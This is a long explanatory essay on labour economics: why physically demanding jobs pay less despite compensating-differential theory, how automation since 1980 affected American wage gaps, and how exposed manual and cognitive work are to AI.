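An experienced manual worker who moves to an office job loses some of the pay that manual skill earned in the old one. Jung estimates that the manual skill built up over ten years of manual work adds about 0.27 to log pay in that work, but only 0.06 in white-collar work. The worker's cognitive skill becomes more valuable after the move, which makes up for part of the loss. Pay could still change little or even fall at first, although someone who had spent those ten years in an office might earn far more.

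Fixed effects can understate how much a career in cognitive work eventually pays. In Yamaguchi's model, moving an average new worker from the 10th to the 90th percentile of cognitive complexity raises pay by only about 1 percent at first. Ten years of learning in the more complex job would add roughly 0.23 to log pay, or 26 percent. The equivalent estimate for complex manual work is 0.33 in log pay, although it is less precise. A carpenter who keeps learning can gain much more from staying in the trade than a labourer whose job offers little to learn.

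## Physical demands, working conditions and pay

Physically heavy jobs pay less on average than light ones. *The Requirements of Jobs* (Gittleman, Monaco and Nestoriak, 2018) reports that, in the American jobs it covers, sedentary and light work paid an average of $24.34 an hour in late 2014. Medium work paid $19.61 and heavy work $18.57, or 24 percent less than sedentary and light work. The theory of compensating differentials, which goes back to Adam Smith, predicts the opposite for workers with the same skills. If one warehouse has forklifts and another expects its staff to carry sacks by hand, the second should have to pay more, or its staff would leave for the first.

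The theory and the averages don't necessarily conflict, because heavy and light jobs mostly go to different people.

### What employers report about strength

The Bureau of Labor Statistics developed the Occupational Requirements Survey with the Social Security Administration, which has to judge whether people who claim disability benefits could still do some kind of work. The bureau's field economists ask American employers about the lifting, standing, climbing, noise, heat and heights involved in their jobs, as well as the education and mental demands. The O*NET manual scores measure handwork, so a watch repairer could score high on them and still be at the bottom of the survey's strength scale.

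| Strength level | Heaviest load, for up to a third of the day | Share of workers, 2025 | Occupation in which most workers are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | Up to 10 pounds | 30.3% | Software developers |
| Light | 11 to 25 pounds | 33.7% | Waiters and waitresses |
| Medium | 26 to 50 pounds | 29.1% | Construction labourers |
| Heavy | 51 to 100 pounds | 6.2% | Butchers and meat cutters |
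| Very heavy | Over 100 pounds | 0.7% | None listed |

The shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, and the definitions and occupations come from its *Strength levels*. The weight limits are lower for loads that workers carry for more of the day. Carrying 40-pound boxes makes a job medium if it takes up a quarter of the day, and heavy if it takes up half. A job with very little lifting counts as light rather than sedentary if it involves standing for more than a third of the day.

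The scale reflects the heaviest thing a worker lifts more than how tiring the day is. Someone who feeds horses and lifts a 30-pound bag of grain for a few minutes a day has a job rated medium, while a waiter who stands for the whole shift usually has one rated light. About 81 percent of childcare workers have medium-rated jobs, compared with 78 percent of construction labourers.

The survey also covers hazards. In 2025, 35.2 percent of workers had to spend some time outdoors and 3.3 percent worked in loud noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026) reports that 7.8 percent were exposed to heights that year.

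### Strength and wages in the same jobs

Gittleman and colleagues used a trial run of the survey that covered 7,109 jobs at 1,851 workplaces between October 2014 and May 2015. About a third of the sampled workplaces were also in the bureau's pay survey, so the researchers could add employers' wage records for 1,523 of the jobs. For these jobs, the requirements and the wage describe the same job at the same workplace, not an occupation as a whole.

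The regressions model the log of a job's average hourly pay. They control for the job's mental demands, industry, workplace size, union coverage, full-time status and whether the employer is private. One version also controls for required education, and the other controls instead for the time it takes to learn the job. Strength is the only physical demand in either version. The table compares each strength level with sedentary work, with standard errors in parentheses.

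| Strength level | Education held constant | Learning time held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.040 (0.044) | 0.039 (0.047) |
| Medium | 0.009 (0.049) | −0.030 (0.051) |
| Heavy | 0.005 (0.082) | 0.012 (0.090) |
| Very heavy | 0.050 (0.067) | 0.039 (0.070) |

All eight coefficients are close to zero, so the pay gap between heavy and lighter jobs has almost disappeared. Mental demands matter far more. Jobs with very complex tasks paid about 93 percent more than otherwise similar jobs with very simple ones. Adding mental demands and strength also roughly halved the coefficients on education. But Gittleman and colleagues didn't run a regression that included strength and left out both education and mental demands, so their results don't show how much of the original gap education and mental demands each explain.

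The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a premium. Only about 8 percent of jobs in the trial were heavy or very heavy, and the 95 percent confidence interval for heavy work runs from 14 percent lower pay to 18 percent higher.

Some extra pay for unpleasant work may not show up in the strength coefficients. The wage measure leaves out overtime premiums and extra pay for night or weekend shifts. Holding industry constant could hide more. In the version of the regression that includes education, construction paid the most of any industry, 28 percent more than mining and utilities for the same requirements. If part of that difference makes up for danger and bad weather, the regression attributes it to construction rather than to physical demands.

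Jobs that require heavy lifting seem to be more dangerous. Gittleman and colleagues compared injury and illness rates across 48 groups of occupations and, holding nine other job requirements constant, found higher rates where workers lift heavier loads. Any pay premium for heavy work would therefore have to compensate workers for some risk of injury as well as for the effort.

### Few jobs are easy in both ways

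Jobs that are less physically demanding usually take longer to learn. *The Physical Exertion Requirements of Unskilled Work* uses the government survey to estimate how many American jobs are both sedentary and quick to learn. About 34.1 percent of workers have jobs that a person can learn in a month or less, and 29.3 percent have sedentary jobs. If these two features were unrelated, 10.0 percent of workers (0.341 × 0.293) would have jobs with both. The actual share is 3.6 percent, or about 5.6 million people. Of the quick-to-learn jobs, 11 percent are sedentary, compared with 39 percent of all other jobs.

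General office clerks have the largest number of jobs that are both sedentary and learnable in a month or less, about 728,000. Fast food and counter workers have about 3.5 million jobs that can be learned that quickly, but essentially none of them are sedentary.

The economist David Weaver, writing in RealClearMarkets, found the same trade-off across 22 broad occupational groups. In groups where the share of workers who need a minimum level of education is 10 percentage points higher, the share of the day spent standing is 8.7 points lower. People in legal occupations stand for about 15 percent of the day, compared with 97 percent for people who prepare and serve food, whose jobs generally have no education requirement.

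Skilled trades are an exception. In the trial data, 30 percent of construction and extraction jobs involved heavy or very heavy work, and 30 percent took more than four years to learn, compared with 18 percent of all jobs.

The trade-off is mostly between occupations and much weaker within them. *The Physical Exertion Requirements of Unskilled Work* multiplies the two shares within each detailed occupation, as if they were unrelated there, and adds up the results to get 3.7 percent, almost exactly the true figure. Comparing heavier and lighter jobs in the same occupation would therefore be a good way to separate strain from skill, but Gittleman and colleagues had data on too few jobs to try it.

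### How skill can hide a premium

Take two invented jobs, moving pianos and tuning them. Suppose that all employers pay according to the same rule:

hourly pay = 15 + 5 × skill level + 3 if the work is heavy

Moving pianos is heavy work at skill level 1, so it pays 15 + 5 + 3, or 23 dollars. Tuning is light work at level 3 and pays 15 + 15, or 30 dollars. Movers get 3 dollars an hour for the strain and still earn 7 dollars less than tuners. In general:

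pay gap = premium for strain − price of skill × difference in skill

Here that is 3 − 5 × 2 = −7. A survey of these two jobs would show heavy work paying less, even though every employer pays extra for it.

To find the premium, a researcher needs to compare movers with workers in a light job at the same skill level, such as selling tickets at the concert hall, which would pay 20 dollars. Few real jobs are both easy to learn and easy on the body, so such comparisons are rare, and the result depends on how well the data measure skill. If the measure picked up only one of the two skill levels that separate movers from tuners, the estimated effect of heavy work would be 3 − 5, or −2 dollars, and heavy work would wrongly appear to lower pay.

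### What workers would give up to avoid heavy work

In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) instead asked workers to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs. According to their 2019 draft, each of 1,815 workers made ten choices, mostly between two variants of their current job. The wage and two other features, such as the amount of physical activity or paid leave, differed at random. Because of this randomisation, the more physically demanding job isn't also the one that needs less skill.

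The researchers assumed that the value of a job to a worker is

V = βx + δ ln w + other features

where w is the wage and x is 1 for moderate activity and 0 for heavy activity. A worker is then equally happy with a heavy job at wage w and a moderate job that pays a fraction p less if

p = 1 − e^(−β/δ)

Workers would give up an estimated 14.9 percent of their pay to move from a heavy job to a moderate one, so someone who earns 20 dollars an hour in a heavy job would be just as happy with about 17 dollars in a moderate one. The published version puts the figure at 14.5 percent, according to the University of Oregon (2023). Sitting for most of the day was worth slightly less than moderate activity, at 12.0 percent. So people dislike heavy exertion, but many seem to prefer some movement to none.

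*Job preferences of undergraduate nursing students in eastern China* reports a similar pattern. The students would give up about 2,086 yuan a month for medium instead of heavy "working strength", and only 10 yuan more for light. The term may refer to workload in general, not just physical strain.

Some people mind heavy work much more than others. In the American draft, women would give up 19.0 percent of their pay to do moderate instead of heavy physical activity, and men 11.6 percent. Workers aged 62 and over would give up 30.1 percent. College graduates would give up 17.1 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for people with no education beyond high school.

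People in heavy jobs put no clear value on sitting, while people in sitting jobs valued it at 16.0 percent of pay. Perhaps people who mind strain least choose heavy jobs, or perhaps workers get used to it. If workers in heavy jobs do mind strain less, employers can fill those jobs with a premium well below the average worker's valuation of 14.9 percent. Wage data could then show only a small premium even if most people dislike heavy work a good deal.

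Choices between hypothetical jobs may not match what people do when their own pay is at stake. Maestas and colleagues checked this by asking about the same workers' jobs three years later. Among people whose jobs involved moderate physical activity in 2015, those whose jobs still did had valued it at 18.2 percent of pay, compared with 11.0 percent for those whose jobs no longer did. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The evidence was stronger for all the working conditions together. People also accept lower pay in practice. Sorkin (2018) found that 40 percent of direct moves between employers in the United States are to firms that pay less, though the reasons for those moves go well beyond physical strain.

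### Gaps in pay and gaps in job value

A premium for strain raises a worker's pay but doesn't make the job better by the same amount, because some of the money only makes up for the strain. Suppose a piano mover earns 23 dollars an hour, including a 3-dollar premium, and would give up 3 dollars an hour to avoid heavy lifting. His job is then worth the same to him as a light job at 20 dollars. A piano tuner does light work for 30 dollars, so the gap in pay is 7 dollars, while the gap in value is 10. Without the premium, the gap in pay would be 10 dollars and the gap in value 13. In both cases, the pay gap understates how much better the tuner's job is.

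Maestas and colleagues did this calculation for nine kinds of working condition, including schedules, paid leave and physical demands. They added the value of each worker's conditions to the wage:

- The gap between college graduates and other workers rose from 70 percent to 85 percent.
- The worker at the 90th percentile of wages earned 5.4 times as much as the worker at the 10th. With working conditions included, the ratio was 6.2.

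These increases partly reflect tastes, since the draft allows for graduates and better-paid workers valuing good conditions more highly. But graduates also have better conditions. About 6 percent of them did intense physical work, compared with 28 percent of workers without a degree. The average worker would value this difference in physical demands at roughly 3 percent of pay, so most of the increase comes from other conditions.

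The calculation also leaves out benefits such as health insurance and pensions. Monaco and Pierce (2015) found that the share of total compensation made up of benefits was more than twice as large at the 80th percentile of wages as at the 20th. Including benefits would probably widen the gap further.

Counting working conditions widens some gaps but shrinks the gap between women and men by 24 percent in the published version, because women have less strenuous jobs on average and put a higher value on avoiding strain.

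Earnings fall from 62,000 to 35,000 dollars between the 25th and 75th percentiles of relative manual intensity, a gap of 44 percent. Accounting for physical strain would widen that gap. In the extreme case, everyone at the 75th percentile would do heavy work and everyone at the 25th would do moderate work. If workers would give up 14.9 percent of their pay to do moderate instead of heavy work, the 35,000-dollar jobs would be worth the same to them as moderate jobs paying about 29,800 dollars, and the gap would be 52 percent. The real adjustment must be much smaller, because only about 7 percent of American workers have heavy or very heavy jobs.

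### Why the premium may be missing

Omitted ability is the best-known reason. More able workers can get jobs that are both better paid and more comfortable, so if a researcher doesn't fully measure ability, good conditions seem to raise pay. Maestas and colleagues found signs of this in their sample. When they regressed wages on people's actual working conditions, controlling for education and background, the implied value of a condition often had the opposite sign to its value from the choices between hypothetical jobs. They attribute this to unmeasured factors that affect both pay and conditions, a problem for which they cite Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992).

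According to Maestas and colleagues' review, Duncan and Holmlund (1983) found little extra pay for hard physical work even with worker fixed effects, which control for lasting differences in ability. Those differences therefore probably don't fully explain the lack of a premium, although recent gains in skill could still hide one.

Higher earners may also accept lower pay in exchange for easier work. If an engineer could earn 60 dollars an hour on an oil rig but takes 52 in an office, the 8-dollar difference is a premium for the rig, but she still earns far more than a labourer. The data fit this explanation. Workers in the lowest fifth of the wage distribution would give up 47.9 percent of their pay to move from the worst set of working conditions to the best, while those in the highest fifth would give up 61.4 percent. The share doing intense physical work was 26 percent in the lowest fifth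 and 8 percent in the highest. But low-paid workers might also choose easier jobs if they could get them, so the difference in who does heavy work can't be attributed to preferences alone.

Frictions in the job market can keep strenuous jobs from paying a premium, even when workers are equally able. Suppose one hospital pays porters 21 dollars an hour and has hoists for lifting patients, while another pays 19 and has none. A porter who hears only about the second job may take it and do harder work for less pay. Maestas and colleagues cite Dale-Olsen (2006) and Bonhomme and Jolivet (2009) as evidence that such frictions can badly distort estimates of what workers would pay for better conditions. When they do, the lack of a premium is weak evidence about whether workers mind the strain.

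The evidence about employer power is less direct. An employer with few local competitors can offer hard work without extra pay because its staff have few better alternatives. Gittleman and colleagues found that union jobs paid about 34 percent more than non-union jobs with the same requirements, and that workplaces with at least 500 employees paid 18 percent more than those with fewer than 50. Pay therefore depends on more than a job's requirements, and bargaining power is one likely reason. But union and non-union jobs may also differ in their workers and employers, and the study didn't test whether unions raise pay more for heavy jobs than for light ones.

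## Automation and American wages since 1980

The earnings gradient doesn't measure how much automation has changed anyone's pay. Suppose gardeners earned 40 percent less than accountants in 1980 and 45 percent less in 2016. Automation after 1980 can't explain the original 40 percent gap, though it may have helped widen it.

To estimate how much automation widened the wage gap between groups of workers, researchers need each group's wages at two dates and a measure of the tasks it lost to automation in between. Wages from an earlier period also help show whether the groups that lost tasks were already falling behind.

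Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. One group is American-born white men aged 26 to 35 who didn't finish high school. They compared each group's inflation-adjusted hourly wages in the 1980 census with those in survey responses from 2014 to 2018, which they treat as 2016.

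### How many tasks each group lost

In their model, employers give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. If groups don't compete for one another's tasks, automation changes a group's real wage as follows:

change in log wage = (change in log output − share of the group's tasks lost) / λ

λ measures how easily producers can substitute one task for another. Higher output raises every group's wage, while the loss of tasks lowers only the wage of the group that used to do them. With λ equal to 1, a machine that raises output by 2 percent and takes over 10 percent of one group's tasks lowers that group's wage by about 8 percent. Automation can therefore change relative wages a great deal without making the economy much more productive.

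No agency counts lost tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from each industry's labour share, the part of its income that goes to workers. When a robot takes over welding, money that used to go to welders goes to the robot's owner, and the labour share falls. The task displacement of group g is

D_g = Σ_i ω_gi × (r_gi / r_i) × a_i

Here ω_gi is the share of the group's wages that comes from industry i, r_gi is the share of those wages that comes from routine jobs, and r_i is the same share for all workers in the industry. The term a_i is the percentage fall in the industry's labour share that automation caused.

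Suppose a group earns 60 percent of its wages in car factories and 40 percent in restaurants, and automation has lowered the labour share by 30 percent in car factories and 5 percent in restaurants. If the group's work is 1.2 times as routine as the average in car factories and 0.8 times as routine in restaurants, its displacement is 0.6 × 1.2 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.23, which means it has lost about 23 percent of its tasks.

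In their formula, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines can take over only routine tasks, and that every group within an industry loses its routine tasks at the same rate. They class about a third of 1980 occupations as routine. They take each group's mix of industries and jobs from the 1980 census, so later moves out of automated work don't affect the measure.

The estimate of a_i covers 49 industries between 1987 and 2016 and uses only the part of the change in labour share predicted by the adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These three technologies account for 45 percent of the variation between industries. A simpler version, which attributes the whole fall in labour share to automation, gives very similar figures for the 500 groups.

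### Displacement and wage growth

Real wages fell by 12 percent in the fifth of the workforce that lost the most tasks and rose by about 26 percent among the least exposed groups. With the simpler measure, the slope of log wage growth on displacement is −1.6. Young white men without a high-school diploma lost about 25 percent of their tasks, so the slope implies that their log wages grew 0.40 less than those of a group that lost none. Their wages would therefore be about a third lower than if they had grown at the other group's rate.

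When Acemoglu and Restrepo control for education, sex, manufacturing work and the growth of different industries, the slope with the preferred measure changes only to −1.36. It also changes little when they control for other kinds of investment, productivity growth, falling union membership, Chinese imports, or the market power of large firms.

Two other results make a causal reading more plausible. Groups in routine jobs didn't lose ground if their industries automated little, nor did groups in non-routine jobs in industries that automated a lot. A general decline in demand for routine workers, or in certain industries, would have produced a different pattern. Between 1950 and 1980, the groups that would later lose the most tasks also had wage growth much like everyone else's. The slope for those years is −0.28, with a standard error just as large.

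Employment rates also fell by about 4.4 percentage points more in groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks, mostly because people left the labour force.

### What the 50 to 70 percent refers to

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of changes in the American wage structure. They calculate the share as

share = b × Cov(D, Δw) / Var(Δw)

where Δw is a group's change in log wage and b is the slope. The figure is therefore a share of the differences in wage growth between the 500 groups. It isn't a share of the pay gap between manual and cognitive occupations, most of which may be older than the data, or of the differences in pay within each group.

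The share is 53 percent with the main controls and the preferred measure, but about 40 percent if wage trends can also depend on how much a group earned in 1980. In both cases, b is estimated by comparing groups with the same education, but the calculation of the share also applies b to differences between education groups. If college graduates pulled ahead for some other reason that is correlated with low displacement, the share could wrongly include part of their gain.

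The regressions also leave out what displaced workers do next. Many compete for other groups' tasks, which spreads the losses. In a larger model that includes this competition, automation accounts for about half of the changes in the wage structure and 80 percent of the rise in the college wage premium. It lowers the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8 percent. For Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 without a diploma, the added competition turns a 2.6 percent gain into a 3.3 percent loss. These results depend on values taken from other studies, such as a 30 percent cost saving whenever a machine replaces a worker.

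### Objections to the estimate

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Automation Is Not to Blame for the Growth of Income Inequality* (2021) that the timing of automation does not match the rise in inequality. It points out that wages began to diverge around 1981, when unions were weakening, the minimum wage was stagnating and low-skill immigration was rising. Automation was faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality fell, and productivity grew slowly for much of the period after 1981.

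The point about slow productivity growth is the easiest to answer. In the model, machines took over tasks worth about 10 percent of national income and did them 30 percent more cheaply, which raises productivity by only about 3 percent over 36 years. The control for unions partly answers the point about policy. It captures falling union membership in the industries where a group works, but probably misses how weaker unions affected pay elsewhere.

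The stability of the wage structure before the mid-1970s is harder to explain, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave it to future research. New tasks for workers may have offset automation in the 1950s and 1960s, but their model doesn't include new tasks, and they don't test this explanation.

Mishel (2022), in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, argues that automation has not been a significant cause of wage inequality since the mid-1990s. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the fuller case in *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*. About 60 percent of the rise in wage inequality happened among people with the same level of education, and explanations based on education or occupation don't account for the gains of the top 1 percent. The timing doesn't fit these explanations either. The college wage premium grew by 1.00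 log points a year from 1979 to 2000 but only 0.13 a year from 2000 to 2019, while the gap between the 95th percentile and the median kept growing.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that automation explains inequality as a whole. They weaken the estimate for the 500 groups less, because it does not cover differences within groups and the link between displacement and wages is comparable before and after 2000. But automation's overall role could be smaller. If 40 percent of the rise in inequality was between education groups and automation caused half of that, automation caused about a fifth of the total. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the 500 groups capture more differences than education alone.

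The existence of a displacement effect is on firmer ground than its size. Restrepo's survey of the research finds wide qualitative support for it.

### The same workers before and after a new technology

A group in 2016 contains different people from the same group in 1980. As more Americans finish high school, for example, those who don't may be less skilled relative to everyone else, and their wages could fall behind even without automation. Records of individual workers reduce this problem.

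*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) links workers' occupations to their Social Security earnings from the early 1980s onwards. It measures each occupation's exposure to new technology by comparing the text of important patents with descriptions of the occupation's tasks. It counts a patent as labour-saving if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting (helping people do the work) if it resembles the non-routine ones.

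Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology had earnings growth 2.5 percentage points lower over the next five years than workers at the median. They were also 1.2 points more likely to lose their job involuntarily. Labour-augmenting technology was also associated with lower earnings growth, by 1.3 points on average and by 4.2 points for workers whose pay was in the top 5 percent among their peers. Kogan and colleagues think these highly paid workers had the most skill in the old methods and so had the most to lose.

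Total employment and wages rose in the occupations and industries exposed to labour-augmenting technology, apparently because new workers benefited. An occupation can therefore do well on average even when its established workers are worse off.

### Why manual intensity is a poor measure of displacement

Many of the tasks that machines took over were clerical. In an interview that EPI quotes, Autor lists answering phones, bookkeeping, copying and filing, as well as many production jobs. Relative manual intensity doesn't distinguish the occupations that machines affected most from the others:

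| | Largely routine | Largely non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Largely manual | Assembly-line machine operators | Gardeners, cleaners |
| Largely cognitive | Bookkeepers, filing clerks | Chief executives, software developers |

Gardeners are the most manual of the nine occupations Boerma and colleagues list, but few of their tasks are routine. Bookkeepers do almost no manual work, and software has taken over much of what they used to do. Boerma and colleagues include routine cognitive work in their cognitive score, so the more exact and repetitive a bookkeeper's work is, the lower the occupation's relative manual intensity, even though software can do that kind of work.

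Workers' exposure to automation also depends on their industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo list legal services and computer services among the industries that automation affected most, along with car making and metals. A secretary in a law firm may therefore have lost more tasks to automation than a machine operator in an industry that automated little, despite doing far less manual work.

The groups that lost the most tasks were in the middle of the 1980 wage distribution, while gardeners and cashiers are near the bottom of today's. Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology caused similar earnings losses in occupations that emphasise manual skills and in those that emphasise cognitive skills.

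### The price of skill and the people who supply it

Even if average pay in manual jobs changes, employers may be paying the same for a given amount of skill. The wage is the price of a unit of skill times the number of units a worker has:

log wage = log price + log quantity of skill

If later generations of cleaners have more schooling, their average wage can hold up while the price of what they do falls.

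Suvorova (2023), in *The Evolution of Prices and Quantities of Occupational Human Capital*, separated the price of skill from its quantity by looking at workers near the end of their careers. By their late forties or early fifties, most people have stopped adding to their skills and haven't yet begun to lose them. If 50-year-old men in an occupation group earn 20 dollars an hour one year and 51-year-olds earn 19.60 the next, the price of their skill has fallen by 2 percent.

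The estimates cover American men in full-time work. "Manual" here means service occupations such as cleaning and cooking, while "routine" includes clerical, sales, production and repair work. "Abstract" means managerial, professional and technical work. After inflation, prices changed as follows between 1970 and 2017:

| Occupation group | Change in the price of skill |
|---|---|
| Abstract | +1.5% |
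| Routine | −15% |
| Manual | −29% |

The price of skill in manual work fell by about 30 percent relative to that in abstract work. This fall is only partly visible in average wages because the skill of men in service jobs grew quickly.

Suvorova reads the results as evidence against the theory that technology mainly hurt routine work, since that theory predicts a rise in the price of manual skill relative to routine skill. The rise between 1980 and 2010 was only 3.7 log points. Earlier estimates by Cortes and by Böhm, which assumed that the population's skills stayed the same across generations, put it at 17 and 33 log points over similar periods. According to Suvorova, service workers' pay caught up with routine workers' pay mainly because service workers became more skilled.

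This is easier to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings than with a simple story about routine jobs. In their model, displaced factory and office workers compete for service jobs, which lowers pay in those jobs too. Suvorova's routine group also combines industries that automated a great deal with others that hardly automated, and the 2022 study found losses only in the heavily automated industries.

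Suvorova's method assumes that older workers' skills stay constant, but the losses that Kogan and colleagues found among these workers raise a doubt about this. If new technology makes a 52-year-old man's skills obsolete, the method counts his loss as a fall in the price of his skills, when in fact he has less skill to sell.

### Jobs that changed without changing their names

Much of the change in job tasks took place within occupations. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) counted words describing each kind of task in about 4.2 million job advertisements published in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Boston Globe between 1960 and 2000. Words for routine cognitive work fell from 1.01 to 0.57 per thousand, and words for routine manual work fell even faster. Words for interactive work, which involves dealing with other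 people, rose from 3.36 to 5.83 per thousand.

Over the same period, the gap between men at the 90th and 10th percentiles of earnings grew by 42 log points. Atalay and colleagues calculated that it would have grown by 23 log points if only the mix of tasks had changed and the pay for each task had stayed the same. The decline of routine manual tasks contributed 14 of those points and the growth of interactive tasks contributed 9, while non-routine manual work contributed little.

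Holding each occupation's task scores constant across years reduced the effect from 23 log points to 4, so fixed scores can hide most of it. The calculation is an accounting exercise and doesn't show why the tasks changed. Machines are only one possible reason.

### The gradient before computers

In Suvorova's data, men in service occupations already earned less than men in routine occupations in the early 1970s, before computers reached most offices, and men in abstract occupations earned more than either. The gap between service and routine occupations has since narrowed, while both have fallen further behind abstract work. The data compare three broad groups of full-time men, and the manual group, service occupations, leaves out much of the production and repair work that counts as manual in O*NET scores. The comparison therefore shows a pay gap, but not how steeply pay fell as relative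 manual intensity rose.

Overall wage inequality was also large before 1980. Atalay and colleagues' figures imply that a worker at the 90th percentile earned about 5.0 times as much as one at the 10th in 1960, and 6.5 times as much in 2000. Measured in logs, the 1960 gap was about 86 percent as large as the 2000 gap. If the gap between manual and cognitive occupations grew similarly, automation since 1980 could account for only a modest part of it.

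### How automation changes occupational averages

Even a rise in the gradient wouldn't measure the effect of automation, because automation also changes who works in each occupation. Suppose four filing clerks earn 16, 18, 22 and 24 dollars an hour, and four cleaners earn 12, 14, 14 and 16. Software takes over the work of the two lowest-paid clerks, who become cleaners at 15 dollars an hour.

| | Before | After |
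|---|---|---|
| Average for clerks | 20.00 | 23.00 |
| Average for cleaners | 14.00 | 14.33 |
| Gap | 6.00 | 8.67 |
| Average for all eight workers | 17.00 | 16.50 |

Average pay rises in both occupations, although nobody got a raise and two people took a pay cut. This happens because the remaining clerks were already the best paid, and the two who became cleaners earn slightly more than the average cleaner. The gap between manual and clerical pay widens by 2.67 dollars even though no machine has taken over any cleaning. If software had instead replaced the two best-paid clerks, and they had also become cleaners at 15 dollars, the gap would have shrunk to 2.67 dollars. A cross-section of occupations can't separate these moves between jobs from changes in what each job pays.

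Whether automating manual work raises or lowers a job's pay also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. A workshop assistant might spend half the day setting up lathes, which is worth $30 an hour, and half sweeping and carrying, which is worth $14, so the job pays $22. If the workshop buys lathes that set themselves up, the assistant is left with a $14 job. If it instead buys a robot that sweeps and carries, and there is enough setting-up to fill the day, the job is worth $30.

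There is evidence that employers have tended to automate jobs that pay workers unusually well. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) defines a rent as the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or a licensing rule. Extra pay for danger or rare skill doesn't count. Suppose an assembler earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job. A robot that does the work for $24 an hour saves the firm $3, even though it costs $4 more than the assembler could earn elsewhere.

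If automation removes jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere, the best-paid members of a group of workers exposed to it should lose the most. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest wage losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the wage distribution within groups. They estimate that the jobs workers lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than those workers could earn elsewhere.

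On these new estimates, automation explains 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. But the loss of well-paid jobs makes wages within an exposed group more equal. This strengthens Mishel's point about inequality within groups, because automation seems to have reduced it among the most exposed workers.

### Automation and the average wage

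Automation can raise wages on average while lowering them for some groups. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 model, automation raised the average real wage by 5.2 percent between 1980 and 2016 but lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8 percent.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about the average. They start from an identity:

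average wage = labour share × output per hour

If automation lowers the labour share from 60 to 55 percent but raises output per hour from 50 to 60 dollars, the average hourly wage rises from 30 to 33 dollars. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also find that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

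The estimate assumes competitive markets. If the labour share fell because firms gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall with it. The estimate also depends on the units used for capital, because their formula calculates the gain from a lower labour share using the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in cents instead of dollars would change the answer. They also say that a fall in the labour share can raise the average wage while increasing inequality and lowering pay in some sectors.

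## Artificial intelligence and the pay of manual work

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI systems could do or help with. It is highest in well-paid cognitive work and lowest in manual work, because chatbots can draft letters but can't lay bricks. Earlier automation harmed workers in the middle of the wage distribution most. If AI lowers the value of what well-paid office workers do, it could shrink the pay gap between cognitive and manual occupations.

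### How much work language models could speed up

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimated how much American work is exposed to AI. The two MIT researchers combined O*NET's task descriptions with 2024 pay data from the American Community Survey. They used 2023 ratings that sort tasks into three groups: those where a chatbot could at least halve the time needed, those where only other software built on a language model could, and those where neither could. The ratings describe what is technically possible, not what employers have adopted.

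| What could halve the time | Share of labour input | Share of labour cost | Pay relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (unexposed) | 42.9% | 33.6% | 0.78 |
| A chatbot alone | 15.0% | 15.1% | 1.01 |
| Software built on a language model | 42.0% | 51.2% | 1.22 |

The last column is the share of cost divided by the share of labour input. This ratio is 0.78 for unexposed work and 1.16 for the two exposed groups together, so unexposed work costs about a third less than exposed work for the same amount of labour (0.78/1.16 = 0.67). Bouquet and Sheffi put unexposed work at about 45 percent of labour input and 34 percent of cost in their introduction, which would make the gap 37 percent.

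Manual tasks make up 63.5 percent of unexposed work but less than 3 percent of each exposed group. These shares imply that about 94 percent of manual work is unexposed, compared with about 22 percent of all other work. Much of the other unexposed work involves dealing with people.

Bouquet and Sheffi divided each occupation's total pay among its tasks in proportion to labour input. If a dentist earns 90 dollars an hour, both drilling teeth and writing up notes count as 90-dollar work. The gap of a third therefore reflects the same earnings gradient across occupations, because unexposed tasks are concentrated in lower-paid ones. It doesn't measure differences in what employers pay for particular tasks.

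The task shares are also rough, because O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi count an hourly task as 2,080 occurrences a year and a daily one as 260. A receptionist who answers the phone every hour and does the accounts once a day would appear to spend 89 percent of the time on the phone, even if the accounts take three hours. When they assumed that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the original shares accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the new ones.

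### Chatbot use and wages

Chatbot use shows a similar pattern. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns 2025), a study for the research group Equitable Growth, used data from Anthropic, which matched conversations with its chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks. About 15 percent of conversations involved thinking creatively, an item in the standard analytical score, while none involved operating vehicles or equipment, an item in the standard physical score.

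Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns added up the conversations for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that workers do often, and compared the totals with hourly wages in 2024. About 30 percent of workers with at least a bachelor's degree were in high-exposure occupations. They report that 1 percent more exposure goes with 0.5 percent higher pay after controlling for job content, personal background and economic characteristics.

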